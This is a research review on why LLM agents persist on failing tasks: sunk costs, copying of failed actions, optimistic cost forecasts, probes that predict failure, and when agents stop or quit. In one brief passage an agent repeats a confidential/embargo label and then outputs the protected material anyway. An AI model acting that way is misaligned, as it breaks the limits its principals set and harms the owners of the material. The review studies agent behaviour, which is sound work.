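An agent spending its own tokens faces a different decision from a model answering a written scenario. In the scenario, the money belongs to an imaginary company, and answering "continue" uses no more of the model's budget than answering "stop". The researcher also states the remaining cost, the prospects and sometimes the alternative, all of which an agent has to estimate for itself. An agent could treat sunk costs as irrelevant and still persist because it predicts that its next attempt will succeed.

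A scenario also forces the model to consider stopping, since that is part of the question. A coding agent on its fortieth step usually receives an error message and produces another fix. Nobody asks it whether the task is still worth the tokens, so it may never apply a rule that it would state correctly if asked. A scenario also summarizes the past in a sentence or two, while an agent's context contains its earlier reasoning in full, including its arguments for the approach that is now failing.

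One experiment could connect the two kinds of evidence. A researcher would pause an agent partway through a failing task and give a fresh copy of the model a written summary of the resources still needed, the chance of success and the best alternative. If the copy recommended stopping but the agent carried on, ignorance of the rule could not explain the agent's persistence. The researcher could then give the agent the same summary. If it stopped, it had probably made a poor estimate or never considered whether to stop. If it still carried on, the most likely cause would be the record of its past work.

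## How a record of failed work changes what a search agent does next

At each step of a task, a language model rereads the record of its past work, often including its own earlier reasoning, because it carries nothing over by itself. Past work is therefore part of the input to every later decision. Unlike the agent in PointMaze, which could not tell five steps from forty-five, a language-model agent can read the record of all forty-five.

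Past work can steer a search agent without anything like a feeling of loss. Suppose the record contains ten failed searches about a festival's organizing committee. Ordinary writing usually stays on its topic and reuses its names, so a model trained on it will tend to make the eleventh search about the committee too. But the ten failed searches are also a reason to look elsewhere. Researchers can find out which influence is stronger by changing the record and keeping the task the same.

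### A search task with a planted dead end

Xiao and Yu (2026) used 200 fictional worlds in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. Each world has 19 to 29 documents, most of them a sentence or two long, about invented people, organizations and events, so a model cannot answer from memory. The researchers also know exactly which documents lead to the answer.

The agent has two tools. One searches by keyword and returns the titles and snippets of up to three documents, and the other opens a document in full. The agent may make 12 calls in total before it has to answer.

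One question asks which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The answer takes four documents:

1. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation.
2. Dagny Hollman led that delegation and served as curator.
3. Hollman left in 1951 to establish a new organization in Harrowgate.
4. Cobalt Laboratories opened in Harrowgate in 1951, with Hollman as its founding director.

A second chain of documents runs from the organizing committee of the Norwick Trials through a person called Ilsa Kalvane to Meridian Analytics, but it never connects to the answer.

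Before the agent does anything, Xiao and Yu insert 0, 2, 5 or 10 steps of fabricated work into its record. Each step is a search along the committee chain, followed by the results the search tool actually returns for it. The record then includes an instruction to continue from where the agent left off and answer the question. The inserted steps do not count towards the 12 calls. An agent with ten dead-end steps can therefore do as much new searching as an agent with none, so persistence cannot be a sensible response to a shrinking budget.

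The length of a record alone might change an agent's behavior, so Xiao and Yu also wrote a neutral ten-step history as a control. It has the same number of results per page as the dead-end history, and its total length is within 5 percent. Its searches are about unrelated people and organizations in the same world, and include neither the route to the answer nor any candidate answer.

### How often the agents changed course

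Xiao and Yu count a switch when at least one of the agent's own searches returns a page on which most of the documents (at least two on a full page of three) belong to the productive route. The program that created the documents also labelled them, so nobody has to judge what the agent was trying to do. An agent with no history has nothing to switch from, so in its case the measure only shows whether it found the productive route.

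If p₀, p_N and p_D are the switch rates with no history, the neutral history and the ten-step dead-end history, the total loss of switching splits into two parts:

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next switched in 100 percent of worlds with no history, 87 percent with the neutral history and 23.5 percent with the dead-end history. The 13-point drop from no history to the neutral history is the effect of having a long record of any kind, and the further 63.5-point drop is the effect of the dead-end content.

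Every other model that ran all three conditions switched in every world after the neutral history, so only the second part is left for them:

| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 (55.3 to 70.1) |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 (12.4 to 23.4) |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 (10.3 to 20.6) |
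| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 (4.4 to 12.6) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 (4.0 to 12.0) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 (3.3 to 11.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 (2.1 to 9.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 (0.9 to 7.2) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) |

The effect is statistically clear in eight of the nine models, but it is mostly small. The median is 7.5 points, and Luna's 3.6 points come from seven worlds out of 197. Qwen is a clear outlier, so an average over all nine models would describe none of them well. (A tenth model, Fable 5, has a safety layer that blocks fabricated tool histories, so it could not take part.)

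The rates of 100 percent also don't rule out an effect of record length. The worlds are tiny and 12 calls are plenty, so a long neutral record could make a model slightly worse at searching without stopping it from finding the route. A harder task might reveal an effect of length in the other eight models as well.

### Whose work it was

Xiao and Yu also tested whether responsibility for the earlier work matters, as Staw's account of escalation would predict. They presented the dead-end work as notes above the question, with one line for each step. One version described the notes as the agent's own work so far, and the other attributed the same notes to a previous assistant.

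None of the ten models showed a detectable difference. For eight of them, the estimates were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Qwen had the largest gap, switching 8 points less often after the other assistant's work, the opposite of what attachment to its own work would predict. That gap narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056) even before correction for the number of models tested.

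Telling a model that it did some work is a weak way to make the work its own, so Xiao and Yu also ran an exploratory version with no fabricated history. The agent ran every search itself, but the results of the first five favored the dead end. It had a fair chance to switch only from the sixth search on.

Many runs ended before a sixth search. Qwen reached one in 25 of 200 runs and switched in 24 of those. Haiku 4.5 reached one in 76 of 196 runs and switched in about half of those. Opus 5 reached one in 199 of 200 runs and switched in 85 percent of those.

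These figures are weak evidence about sunk costs, partly because there was no neutral version for comparison. Only agents still inclined to keep looking made a sixth search, so Qwen's 24 out of 25 does not contradict its 23.5 percent in the main experiment. Some agents that did not switch may also have run out of calls, since they had at most seven left after their first five searches, and fewer if they had opened any documents.

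### Whether this is a sunk-cost effect

The name fits in one respect. The dead-end and neutral histories both contain ten steps, so the total amount of past work is the same. They differ in how much of that work went into the committee chain, and a test for a sunk-cost effect needs this kind of difference.

The name fits badly in other respects. The inserted steps had no price and did not use up any of the agent's own calls. The lack of an ownership effect counts against explanations based on a need to justify one's own choices, although a strict sunk-cost effect does not require that the decision-maker did the spending.

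A dead-end history also gives an agent more reason to doubt the committee chain than a neutral one does. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that the committee chain and another route are equally likely to lead to the answer, and that the right route would produce it within ten steps 80 percent of the time. After ten steps on the committee chain without an answer, the chance that it is the right route drops from 1/2 to 1/6 (0.1 out of 0.6). An unbiased agent should therefore switch more readily after a dead-end history. The models switched less readily, so their persistence was probably a mistake, whatever caused it.

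This argument is weaker for short histories. The real route takes four documents, so an agent on a good path would also see two steps without an answer. Qwen's switch rate had already fallen sharply after two dead-end steps. It may have been reasonable for Qwen to follow the lead a little further, though it then had 12 calls in which to switch.

### Other reasons for not switching

The instruction to continue from where the agent left off could explain some of the persistence. In the dead-end history, the agent left off while investigating the committee, so an agent that follows the instruction keeps investigating it. The neutral history moves between unrelated names, with no line of inquiry to continue, so even if it ends with the same instruction, the agent has to go back to the question. Replacing the instruction with a plain request to answer the question would show how much the instruction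 contributes to the persistence.

Agents may also have answered too soon. A run with no productive search counts as a failure to switch, even if the agent answered without searching. The committee chain ends with an organization, which is what the question asks for, so a careless agent might think it had already found the answer. Stopping early is a different mistake from spending 12 more calls on the committee, but the published switch rates combine the two.

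Another part of the study shows that an agent can be kept on the wrong path without any past work. Xiao and Yu added a one-sentence wrong guess to the user's question and checked whether the agent's searches found any document that contradicted it. With the guess added, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's runs that found such a document fell from 76 to 20.5 percent. This drop of 55.5 points is much larger than the 3.6-point drop in switching after ten dead-end steps, though the two measures are not directly comparable.

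The share of Luna's queries containing the guessed name rose from 14 to 79 percent. The search tool matches keywords, so repeating a name brings back more documents about it. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell whether Luna preferred the guess or merely repeated its words. The same problem affects the dead-end test, where an agent that reuses "Ilsa Kalvane" from its record will keep getting the committee chain.

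### Copying a failed action

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this kind of repetition directly in six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). The models worked in a simulated office with 12 tools for tasks such as finding contacts and creating calendar events. Gumaan took a tool call that was bound to fail and compared how likely the model was to write it before and after the record showed it failing.

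In all six models, the failed call became more likely after an error message, when it ought to have become less likely. Among four candidate calls, its average probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. With greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most probable next token, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in 19 percent of cases, up from none before the failure.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral reply that only acknowledged the call. This splits the rise in the call's log-probability into two parts:

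- **Copying:** log P(call, given a record with the call and a neutral reply) − log P(call, given a record without the call)
- **Message:** log P(call, given a record with the call and an error) − log P(call, given a record with the call and a neutral reply)

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying contributed 9.91 and the message 4.00 to a total rise of 13.91 over all the tokens in the call. Across the models, copying accounted for about 83 percent of the rise. In a second set of tests on repairing short programs, the error message pushed the models slightly away from the failed code, but copying had an opposite effect many times larger.

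Copying can also look much like a sunk-cost effect. When the record showed the same call failing twice instead of once, the call's log-probability rose by a further 3.33, and with three failures the rise was 4.03. Each failure added another copy of the call to the record, which may be enough to explain the rise. An observer who saw only the number of failures would conclude that the agent became more committed as it spent more.

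It is unclear how far this applies to the much larger models that Xiao and Yu tested. Within a model family, Gumaan's larger models copied less. If that trend continued, the effect would disappear somewhere between 20 and 79 billion parameters, depending on which model Gumaan leaves out, but Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate. Exact copying also cannot fully explain why agents persist along a chain of documents, because each new search there uses somewhat different words.

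### Repetition and plateaus in longer tasks

Large models also repeat themselves on tasks that run for a hundred steps or more. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces four simulated environments with hidden rules that an agent has to discover by trial and error. In one, the agent must turn on all the lights in a network where each light responds only if certain others are on or off. When a switch does not work, the agent learns only that the switch failed.

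The researchers examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the models they tested. In 13 of them, the model kept repeating invalid actions after the environment had rejected them. Other problems were more common. In 38 runs the model settled on a poor strategy without exploring enough, and in 27 it failed to use information it had already found. (A run could have several problems.)

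Xu and colleagues also calculated a loop ratio for each model, which is the fraction of the agent's actions that repeated the previous action in the same state without making progress. Models with higher loop ratios succeeded less often. For most models, the share of solved tasks levelled off after an initial period, so the later steps of a run solved few additional tasks.

In the lights task, immediately repeating an action in an unchanged state is wasteful because the rules never change during a run. But the experiment never varies how much the agent has already spent, and it gives the agent no other task to use its steps on. Ignorance of the rules better explains most of the failures. When the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro Preview the rules, its success rate rose from 44 to 100 percent. If the agent had been attached to its earlier efforts, learning the rules would have given it no obvious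 reason to drop them. The standard prompt also kept the model's earlier actions and the responses to them but omitted its reasoning, which may have made it harder for the model to remember which theories it had ruled out.

*The Autonomous Sunk-Cost Fallacy*, a 2026 preprint by Jajoo, tested 13 language models in AEOS, a system in which a model writes code to train a classifier, sees how accurate the classifier is, and then either tries again or stops. According to the abstract, leading commercial models and general-purpose local models got stuck in unproductive loops when they were allowed a very large number of attempts. Recent models trained for coding detected when progress had stalled and ended the run.

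The prompts in m4vic's code repository, *AEOS*, show why this is a test of stopping rather than of sunk costs. They allow the agent to stop if it has thoroughly explored several approaches and thinks further improvement is unlikely, and they discourage wasting computing power on tiny gains. But they don't specify how much computing power another attempt would take or what else it could be used for. The agent also starts every run from scratch, so the computing power it has used always rises with the number of results it has seen. A model that kept going because it read "thoroughly explored" strictly would look the same as one that kept going because of the work it had already done.

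The coding models' early stopping is also hard to interpret without knowing what further attempts would have achieved. A model that gave up after two attempts would save even more computing power, but to show better judgment, it would have to stop when further attempts would gain little and continue when they would gain a lot.

### Clearing or rewriting the record

If the record keeps an agent on a bad path, the obvious remedy is to delete it. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends this based on a mathematical model in which each step of a task fails with probability ε₀, rising to ε₁ when the record of a failed attempt stays in view. Yang fitted the model to results from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Independent attempts would have solved 98.6 percent of the problems within three tries, but the actual figure was 81.2 percent. For the model to match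 the actual figure, ε₁ must be 7.1 times ε₀.

Yang's fit does not establish that old records cause later failures, because differences in difficulty between problems could produce the same gap. Suppose an agent always solves 72 percent of the problems and has a 14 percent chance of solving each of the rest on any attempt. Its average success rate per attempt is 76 percent, which would imply about 98.6 percent solved within three tries if all problems were equally hard. It would solve only 82 percent within three, even though no attempt affects any other.

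Gumaan compared several remedies by letting Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 office tasks on its own, with up to six steps for each:

| What happens after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call and the error stay in the record | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
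| The software deletes the call and the error | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| The software replaces them with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| The record stays, but the software blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and blocking together | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failure caused by far the most repetition. The model used greedy decoding, so when its record was restored to what it had been before the failure, it wrote the same call again. Random sampling would reduce this problem, but an agent with no record of its failure still has no reason to avoid repeating it.

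Describing a failed attempt keeps the lesson without repeating the attempt's exact words. In Gumaan's tests, even a bare note that the first attempt had failed, with no diagnosis, removed most of the rise in probability. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models (2026)* gives a similar example from robot logs. A robot with a written memory could record that it had not secured an object, reopen its gripper and try again, while a version without that memory could stay stuck until time ran out. The evidence is a qualitative reading of the logs, so it shows that a record of failure can help but not how often.

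Less repetition did not lead to more success in Gumaan's tests. Only the instruction increased the number of tasks solved, and its effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. The increase, from 33 to 42 percent, was only two tasks out of 24. About 18 percent of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the software expected a tool call, which none of these remedies could fix.

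Clearing the conversation does not seem to be enough for larger coding tasks either. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, studied attempts to fix problems in SymPy, a mathematics library. In one experiment, when an attempt ended in a protocol failure, they discarded the conversation, kept the edited files, and gave the agent a short summary of the files' state. The agent behaved differently, but its success rate did not improve. They describe this as a test of whether stale conversation alone explains the failures, not of more sophisticated ways to manage the record.

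A full restart, which also discards the edits, can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. In Jain and Vedam's data, restarting after 16 of 30 calls appeared to raise one model's success rate by 2.29 points, but the entire gain came from a single failed attempt. A second model's rate fell by 42.29 points because its unfinished attempts were generally worth continuing.

A milder option is to show the agent only its most recent steps. Xu and colleagues tried this on a task of finding compatible versions of software packages. Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded in 65.8 percent of runs with a window of 200 turns, 70.0 percent with 150, 76.7 percent with 100 and 70.8 percent with 50. The researchers conclude that about 100 turns works best. But the task had a limit of 120 steps. If a turn is one step, the agent saw its entire record with either of the two longest windows, so the gap of about 4 points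 between them is chance. A window of 100 turns would then have changed what the agent saw only in the last 20 steps of the longest runs, so it is doubtful that the shorter window caused the whole improvement.

A later version of AEOS leaves the record intact but has a second agent decide when to stop. This reviewer reads the history of attempts and either gives the coding agent a new direction or ends the run. Xiao and Yu's ownership result suggests that the reviewer will not be less affected by a dead end merely because another agent did the work. The reviewer's instructions may matter more, since it is explicitly asked whether the project is stuck in a sunk-cost fallacy and told to suggest a completely different kind of model if the current approach is failing. A fair comparison would require asking the original agent the same question.

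## Forecasting the cost to finish and giving up on failing runs

Whoever decides when to end a run, whether the working agent or a separate reviewer, needs to forecast the chance that more work will succeed and how much compute that work will use. The worked example gave both numbers, but a real agent has to estimate them from a half-finished task. If its estimates are too hopeful, it will persist even when it gives no weight to the compute it has already used.

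Suppose a solution is worth 100 units, and each round of 10,000 tokens costs 10 units and has a 5 percent chance of producing one. Each round then loses 5 units on average. An agent that puts the chance at 50 percent expects to gain 40 units, so it continues, and it makes the same forecast after each failure. It has a 60 percent chance of spending 100 units over ten rounds without finding a solution. Its record would then look like escalation of commitment, although the mistake is in the forecast and in not revising it after nine failures. An agent that took over at the tenth round with the same forecast would also continue, even though it had spent nothing.

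Underestimating all costs does more harm when an agent is deciding whether to stop than when it is choosing between approaches. If the agent in the worked example halves all its cost forecasts, it values continuing at 20 and the fresh approach at 47.5, so it still switches. But at a price of 2 units per thousand tokens, continuing is worth −10 and the halved forecast makes it look worth +10, so an agent choosing between continuing and stopping would wrongly continue.

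### Asking an agent how much it still needs

The most direct test of these forecasts is *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Lin and colleagues recorded an agent's full run on a task, then went back to each turn except the last and showed the same model the record up to that point, with a summary of the tokens used so far. The model had to give a range for the number of tokens it still needed to finish, or answer "impossible". They collected the forecasts after the run because forecasting also uses tokens, which would have been mixed in with those used for the task.

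A range scores points only if the true remaining cost, R, falls inside it:

score = 1 − (upper end − lower end) / R, or 0 if this is negative

If the run needed another 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. A range of 400 to 1,600 scores 0 because it is too wide, and 500 to 900 scores 0 because it doesn't include 1,000. Answering "impossible" on a run that went on to succeed also scores 0.

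The researchers tested five models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B) in four environments. Three measure cost in tokens. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Search-R1 has questions that require several searches, and SWE-bench has real software problems. In the fourth, Warehouse, the agent runs a consumer-electronics distributor and has to forecast money, time and storage space. Warehouse has no natural definition of failure, so the researchers set cash targets and limits that half of the recorded runs met.

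Lin and colleagues report that the forecasts were mostly too low. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the true cost landed above the predicted range more often than below it. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones, but success at a task was only modestly correlated with the quality of the feasibility forecasts (about 0.35 across the 20 combinations). On Search-R1, Opus answered the most questions correctly (75.8 percent), but its ranges contained the true cost 23.1 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for Sonnet.

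The models were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as feasible more than 70 percent of the time after 60 percent of the budget had been used, and this rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

That figure overstates the optimism, because it looks only at runs that turned out badly. If 100 runs each have a 60 percent chance of success at the same point, a perfectly calibrated model will rate all of them feasible, and 40 will fail. Among those 40, the model will have rated success feasible 100 percent of the time.

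"Impossible" is also the wrong threshold for deciding when to stop. A run with a 10 percent chance of earning 100 units at a cost of 20 is not impossible, but an unbiased agent would abandon it. A model that uses the word only for hopeless runs will use it late, even if its forecasts are good. To distinguish optimism from caution about the word, the researchers would need to ask the model for a probability of success and compare it with how often such runs succeed. The model's low forecasts of cost are better evidence of optimism than its late use of "impossible".

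Forecasts did not reliably improve as runs went on. Gemini's score for judging feasibility on Sokoban was 21.9 points higher when averaged over all turns than on the first turn, while Qwen's score on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower.

### Training better forecasts

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast on an easier version of Sokoban. Before training, it judged feasibility correctly 25.5 percent of the time on a test set where guessing would score 50 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on 794 labelled examples raised its accuracy to about 90 percent. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and only needed the right output format. That is possible, but the examples could also have taught it which positions are lost.

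Forecasting the amount was harder. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised the share of ranges that contained the true cost from 10.5 percent to 47 percent, but the midpoint of a typical range was still off by 28 percent. Reinforcement learning alone produced a model that answered "impossible" every time.

A model can always raise coverage above the 47 percent by giving wider ranges. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on ranges that extended 1,000 tokens either side of the true cost, coverage reached 90 to 97 percent, but the typical midpoint error was around 170 percent or more. Such a range is nearly useless when the total budget is 2,500 tokens. Coverage after training was also higher on other tasks, at 56.7 percent for Search-R1 and 78.5 percent for costs in Warehouse. But models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score.

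### Stopping at the first "impossible"

Even a late warning can save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved between 28 percent (Opus) and 64 percent (GPT-5.2) of the tokens used on failed runs. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The totals combine very different results:

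| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs, lowest to highest model | Reported false alarms per check |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0% to 19.4% | 0% to 1.2% |
| Sokoban | 10.8% to 48.0% | 0% to 1.5% |
| SWE-bench | 7.0% to 50.7% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 41.9% to 90.9% | 3.9% to 14.8% |

Warehouse raises the savings but also accounts for most of the false alarms. Its failures are partly artificial because some cash targets were far out of reach, which made those failures easy to recognize. Most Search-R1 runs are so short that there is little left to save.

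The reported false-alarm rates are probably too low, because they seem to be shares of all checks rather than of checks on runs that succeeded. Qwen3's rate on Sokoban is 1 in 1,038, but only 9 of its 128 runs there succeeded, and nine runs of about eleven turns cannot contain 1,038 checks. In Warehouse, GPT-5.2 gave 176 false alarms in 1,279 checks. Only about half of those checks concerned reachable targets, and dividing by that half doubles the rate to 27.5 percent. Each run had ten checks, so the 176 alarms came from at least 18 of the 64 runs with reachable targets, and the policy would have wrongly ended at least those 18.

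The SWE-bench results are the most encouraging for practical use. None of the five models gave a false alarm in the 512 checks sampled for each, and Gemini's warnings would have saved half the tokens on its failed runs.

### When stopping early pays

Stopping early exchanges a few lost solutions for a larger number of saved tokens, so whether it pays depends on what a solution is worth. Write f for the share of runs that fail, s for the share of tokens saved on those runs, C for the price of the tokens in an average failed run, ℓ for the drop in the success rate and V for the value of a solution. Stopping pays when

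f × s × C > ℓ × V, or equivalently V < (f × s / ℓ) × C

GPT-5.2 failed in 48 percent of its runs and Opus in 38 percent. If GPT-5.2 had the largest drop in success and Opus the smallest, which fits their false-alarm rates, then f × s / ℓ is about 7.3 for GPT-5.2 and 6.7 for Opus. So the policy saves more than it loses if a solution is worth less than the tokens used in roughly seven failed runs, or about $14 if each failed run uses $2 of tokens. Many software fixes are worth far more, so a company that can easily afford the tokens should let the agent continue unless false alarms are very rare, as they seem to be on SWE-bench.

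The answer changes if tokens are scarce and similar tasks are waiting. Suppose an agent has 5 million tokens, each run uses 50,000, and 60 percent of runs succeed. It can make 100 runs and solve 60 tasks. If early stopping saves 40 percent of the tokens on failed runs and lowers the success rate to 57 percent, an average run uses 42,000 tokens, so the agent can make 119 runs and solve about 68 tasks. With a fixed budget, early stopping solves more tasks whenever the percentage reduction in tokens per run (here 16 percent) is larger than the percentage reduction in solutions per run (here 5 percent).

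This assumes the tokens go to new tasks. If the agent uses them to retry the tasks it abandoned, the gain will be smaller, because those tasks are likely to be harder than average.

### Predicting failure from activations

A monitor that can read a model's internal activations can use them to forecast failure instead of asking the model. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to do this. After each of an agent's first six rounds, they took the activations in one layer at the last token of its action and used logistic regression to estimate the chance that the run would fail.

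The researchers tested three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B) on TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They collected 800 runs for each model in each environment and tested each probe on tasks left out of its training data. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the probe gave a failing run a higher score than a successful one 86 percent of the time after one round. The signal came later on WebShop, where the same measure for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 59 percent in round one to 90 percent in round three.

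Checking a run several times creates a problem, because a good run has to pass every check. If two checks each pass 98 percent of successful runs, together they pass 98 percent if they reject the same runs, but only 96 percent if they reject different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore set a target for the whole series, such as keeping 90 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. Their method, which they call a cascade, works in four steps:

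1. For each round, choose the share of successful runs that the check must pass, from six options between 85 and 100 percent.
2. On one set of tasks, find the lowest threshold that meets this share with 95 percent confidence.
3. On a second set of tasks, try all 46,656 combinations of shares across the six rounds, and keep those that pass the overall target by at least two percentage points.
4. Use whichever of these saves the most tokens. If none qualifies, stop nothing.

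Early checks can save more tokens, but later ones have better information, and the search finds a balance between them for each model and task. The cascade saved more than the best single check in every combination:

| Task and model | Best single check, keeping 90% of successes | Cascade, keeping 90% | Cascade, keeping 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
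| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

These are percentages of all generated tokens, whereas Lin and colleagues' savings are percentages of the tokens in failed runs, so the two are not comparable. The targets are also averages, so the cascade could keep somewhat fewer successes than planned on a particular split of the data. A firm guarantee requires a separate sample of successful runs. To guarantee keeping 99 percent of successes, that sample must contain at least 299 runs, however good the probe is.

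By the fixed-budget rule, even the weakest result is worth having. Keeping 90 percent of successes while using 24.7 percent fewer tokens gives about 20 percent more solutions for the same budget. But collecting the training data also uses tokens, and Ruan and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed to recover them:

runs to break even = cost of the training data / (tokens saved per run − monitoring cost per run)

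Suppose 800 training runs use 8 million tokens, an average run uses 10,000, the cascade saves 45 percent of that and monitoring takes 500. The net saving is 4,000 tokens a run, so recovering the training tokens takes 2,000 runs. The formula leaves out the value of lost solutions. If half of all runs would succeed, the cascade ends 5 percent of those early, and a solution is worth 100,000 tokens, the average loss is 2,500 tokens a run. Recovering the training tokens then takes about 5,300 runs. If a solution is worth more than 160,000 tokens, the savings never recover them.

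### Whether the agent knows that it is failing

The activations predicted failure in the first rounds, while the agents carried on working. This does not show that the agents knew they were failing and persisted anyway, which would be closer to a sunk-cost error than to optimism.

A probe can predict failure from information that the model itself may not connect with failure. For example, if an agent usually fails on recipes with many ingredients, and its activations record the number of ingredients, a probe trained on past results can predict failure from that number, even though the agent has never seen those results. After one round, much of the signal may just be the difficulty of the task.

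Ruan and colleagues compared their probes with a monitor that used only outward signs, such as the number of error messages and the probability the model gave to its own words. With a target of keeping 95 percent of successful runs, the activation probe saved 41.6 percent of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, while the outward-sign monitor saved 9.9 percent. So the activations contain useful information that those signs lack. A monitor that read the full text of the run might recover some of it.

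Testing whether the agent uses this information would require changing it, for example by shifting the activations in the direction that the probe associates with failure and seeing whether the agent becomes more likely to change course or quit. The agent would need a way to quit, since otherwise it would keep going whether or not its activations indicated failure.

*BAGEN* has a more direct example of a forecast that did not affect what an agent did. In 124 of GPT-5.2's 215 failed runs, the model answered "impossible" at least once when the researchers replayed the record, though it had continued past that point in the original run. But nobody had asked it for a forecast during the original runs, which Lin and colleagues describe as having no budget constraint. The simplest explanation is that the model could judge the run hopeless but did not consider the question while it worked. This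 resembles opportunity-cost neglect more than attachment to past work, and asking for a forecast every few steps might correct it.

### Reasons to stop and permission to quit

Agents also continue when the record already contains a clear reason to stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks for agents that use tools. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail. The agent should act in the first task but refuse or ask a question in the second, for instance because two sources contradict each other or a necessary tool has failed. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

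The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4 percent. On average, the models did the right thing on 80.6 percent of the tasks that called for action and 59.1 percent of those that did not. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after work had begun. In 74 percent of the failures to stop on these tasks, the agent had already received that reason in a tool's output. The models may not always have recognized it as a reason to stop, but in some cases they plainly noticed it. For example, GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking material as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content.

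Liu and colleagues did not find that agents were worse at stopping when the reason to stop appeared partway through a task. We would expect them to be worse if work already done made them harder to stop. The type of problem mattered more than when it became visible. Agents had the most trouble with contradictory evidence and the least with missing tools. This is weak evidence against a sunk-cost effect, since the early and late problems also differed in kind and the agents had rarely done much work when the late ones appeared.

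Agents may persist partly because they have no obvious way to quit. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, 2025) tested this on 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios where the user's request was harmless but left out something important. One prompt did not mention quitting, a second told the agent it could quit at any time if it wanted to, and a third said it must quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information. Another language model rated each run's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

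Merely mentioning the option had very uneven effects. Claude 4 Sonnet quit in 34 percent of scenarios, GPT-5 in under 1 percent and Llama 3.3 70B in none. With the third prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet quit in 72 percent and GPT-5 in 12 percent. Average safety rose by 0.17 points with the second prompt and 0.40 with the third, while average helpfulness barely changed. (The average hides some real losses, such as a fall of 0.31 for GPT-4o with the third prompt.)

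The small effect of the second prompt may not show a "compulsion to act", as Bonagiri and colleagues interpret it, because that prompt gives no reason to quit and an agent that judged the task safe would continue anyway. The third prompt gives a rule, so a high quit rate under it may only mean that a model follows instructions well. The first prompt also let agents end a task with a final answer explaining why they could not go on, and the study has no quit rate for it, so it is unclear how many agents quit only because the researchers mentioned the option.

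Both studies examine whether agents stop when an action could be wrong or harmful. They don't test whether an agent will stop a safe task that is no longer worth the tokens it uses. An instruction for that case would have to state the price of tokens or what else the tokens could be used for.

### Giving up too soon

Agents also sometimes give up too early. *AGON* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that reviews literature, runs experiments and writes papers in more than ten fields. The system sometimes judged an idea infeasible and stopped when the first experiment gave a negative result. Sun and colleagues say that first experiments almost never work and that a bug is usually a more likely explanation than an infeasible idea.

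They attribute this to a lack of motivation, but a bad forecast would have the same result. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being good, bad ideas always fail, and bugs spoil 90 percent of first experiments on good ideas. After one negative result, the idea still has a 47 percent chance of being good (0.45 out of 0.95). An agent that expects good ideas to work the first time 90 percent of the time will put that chance at only 9 percent (0.05 out of 0.55). It will then abandon an idea worth another attempt, even if it reasons correctly from its forecast.

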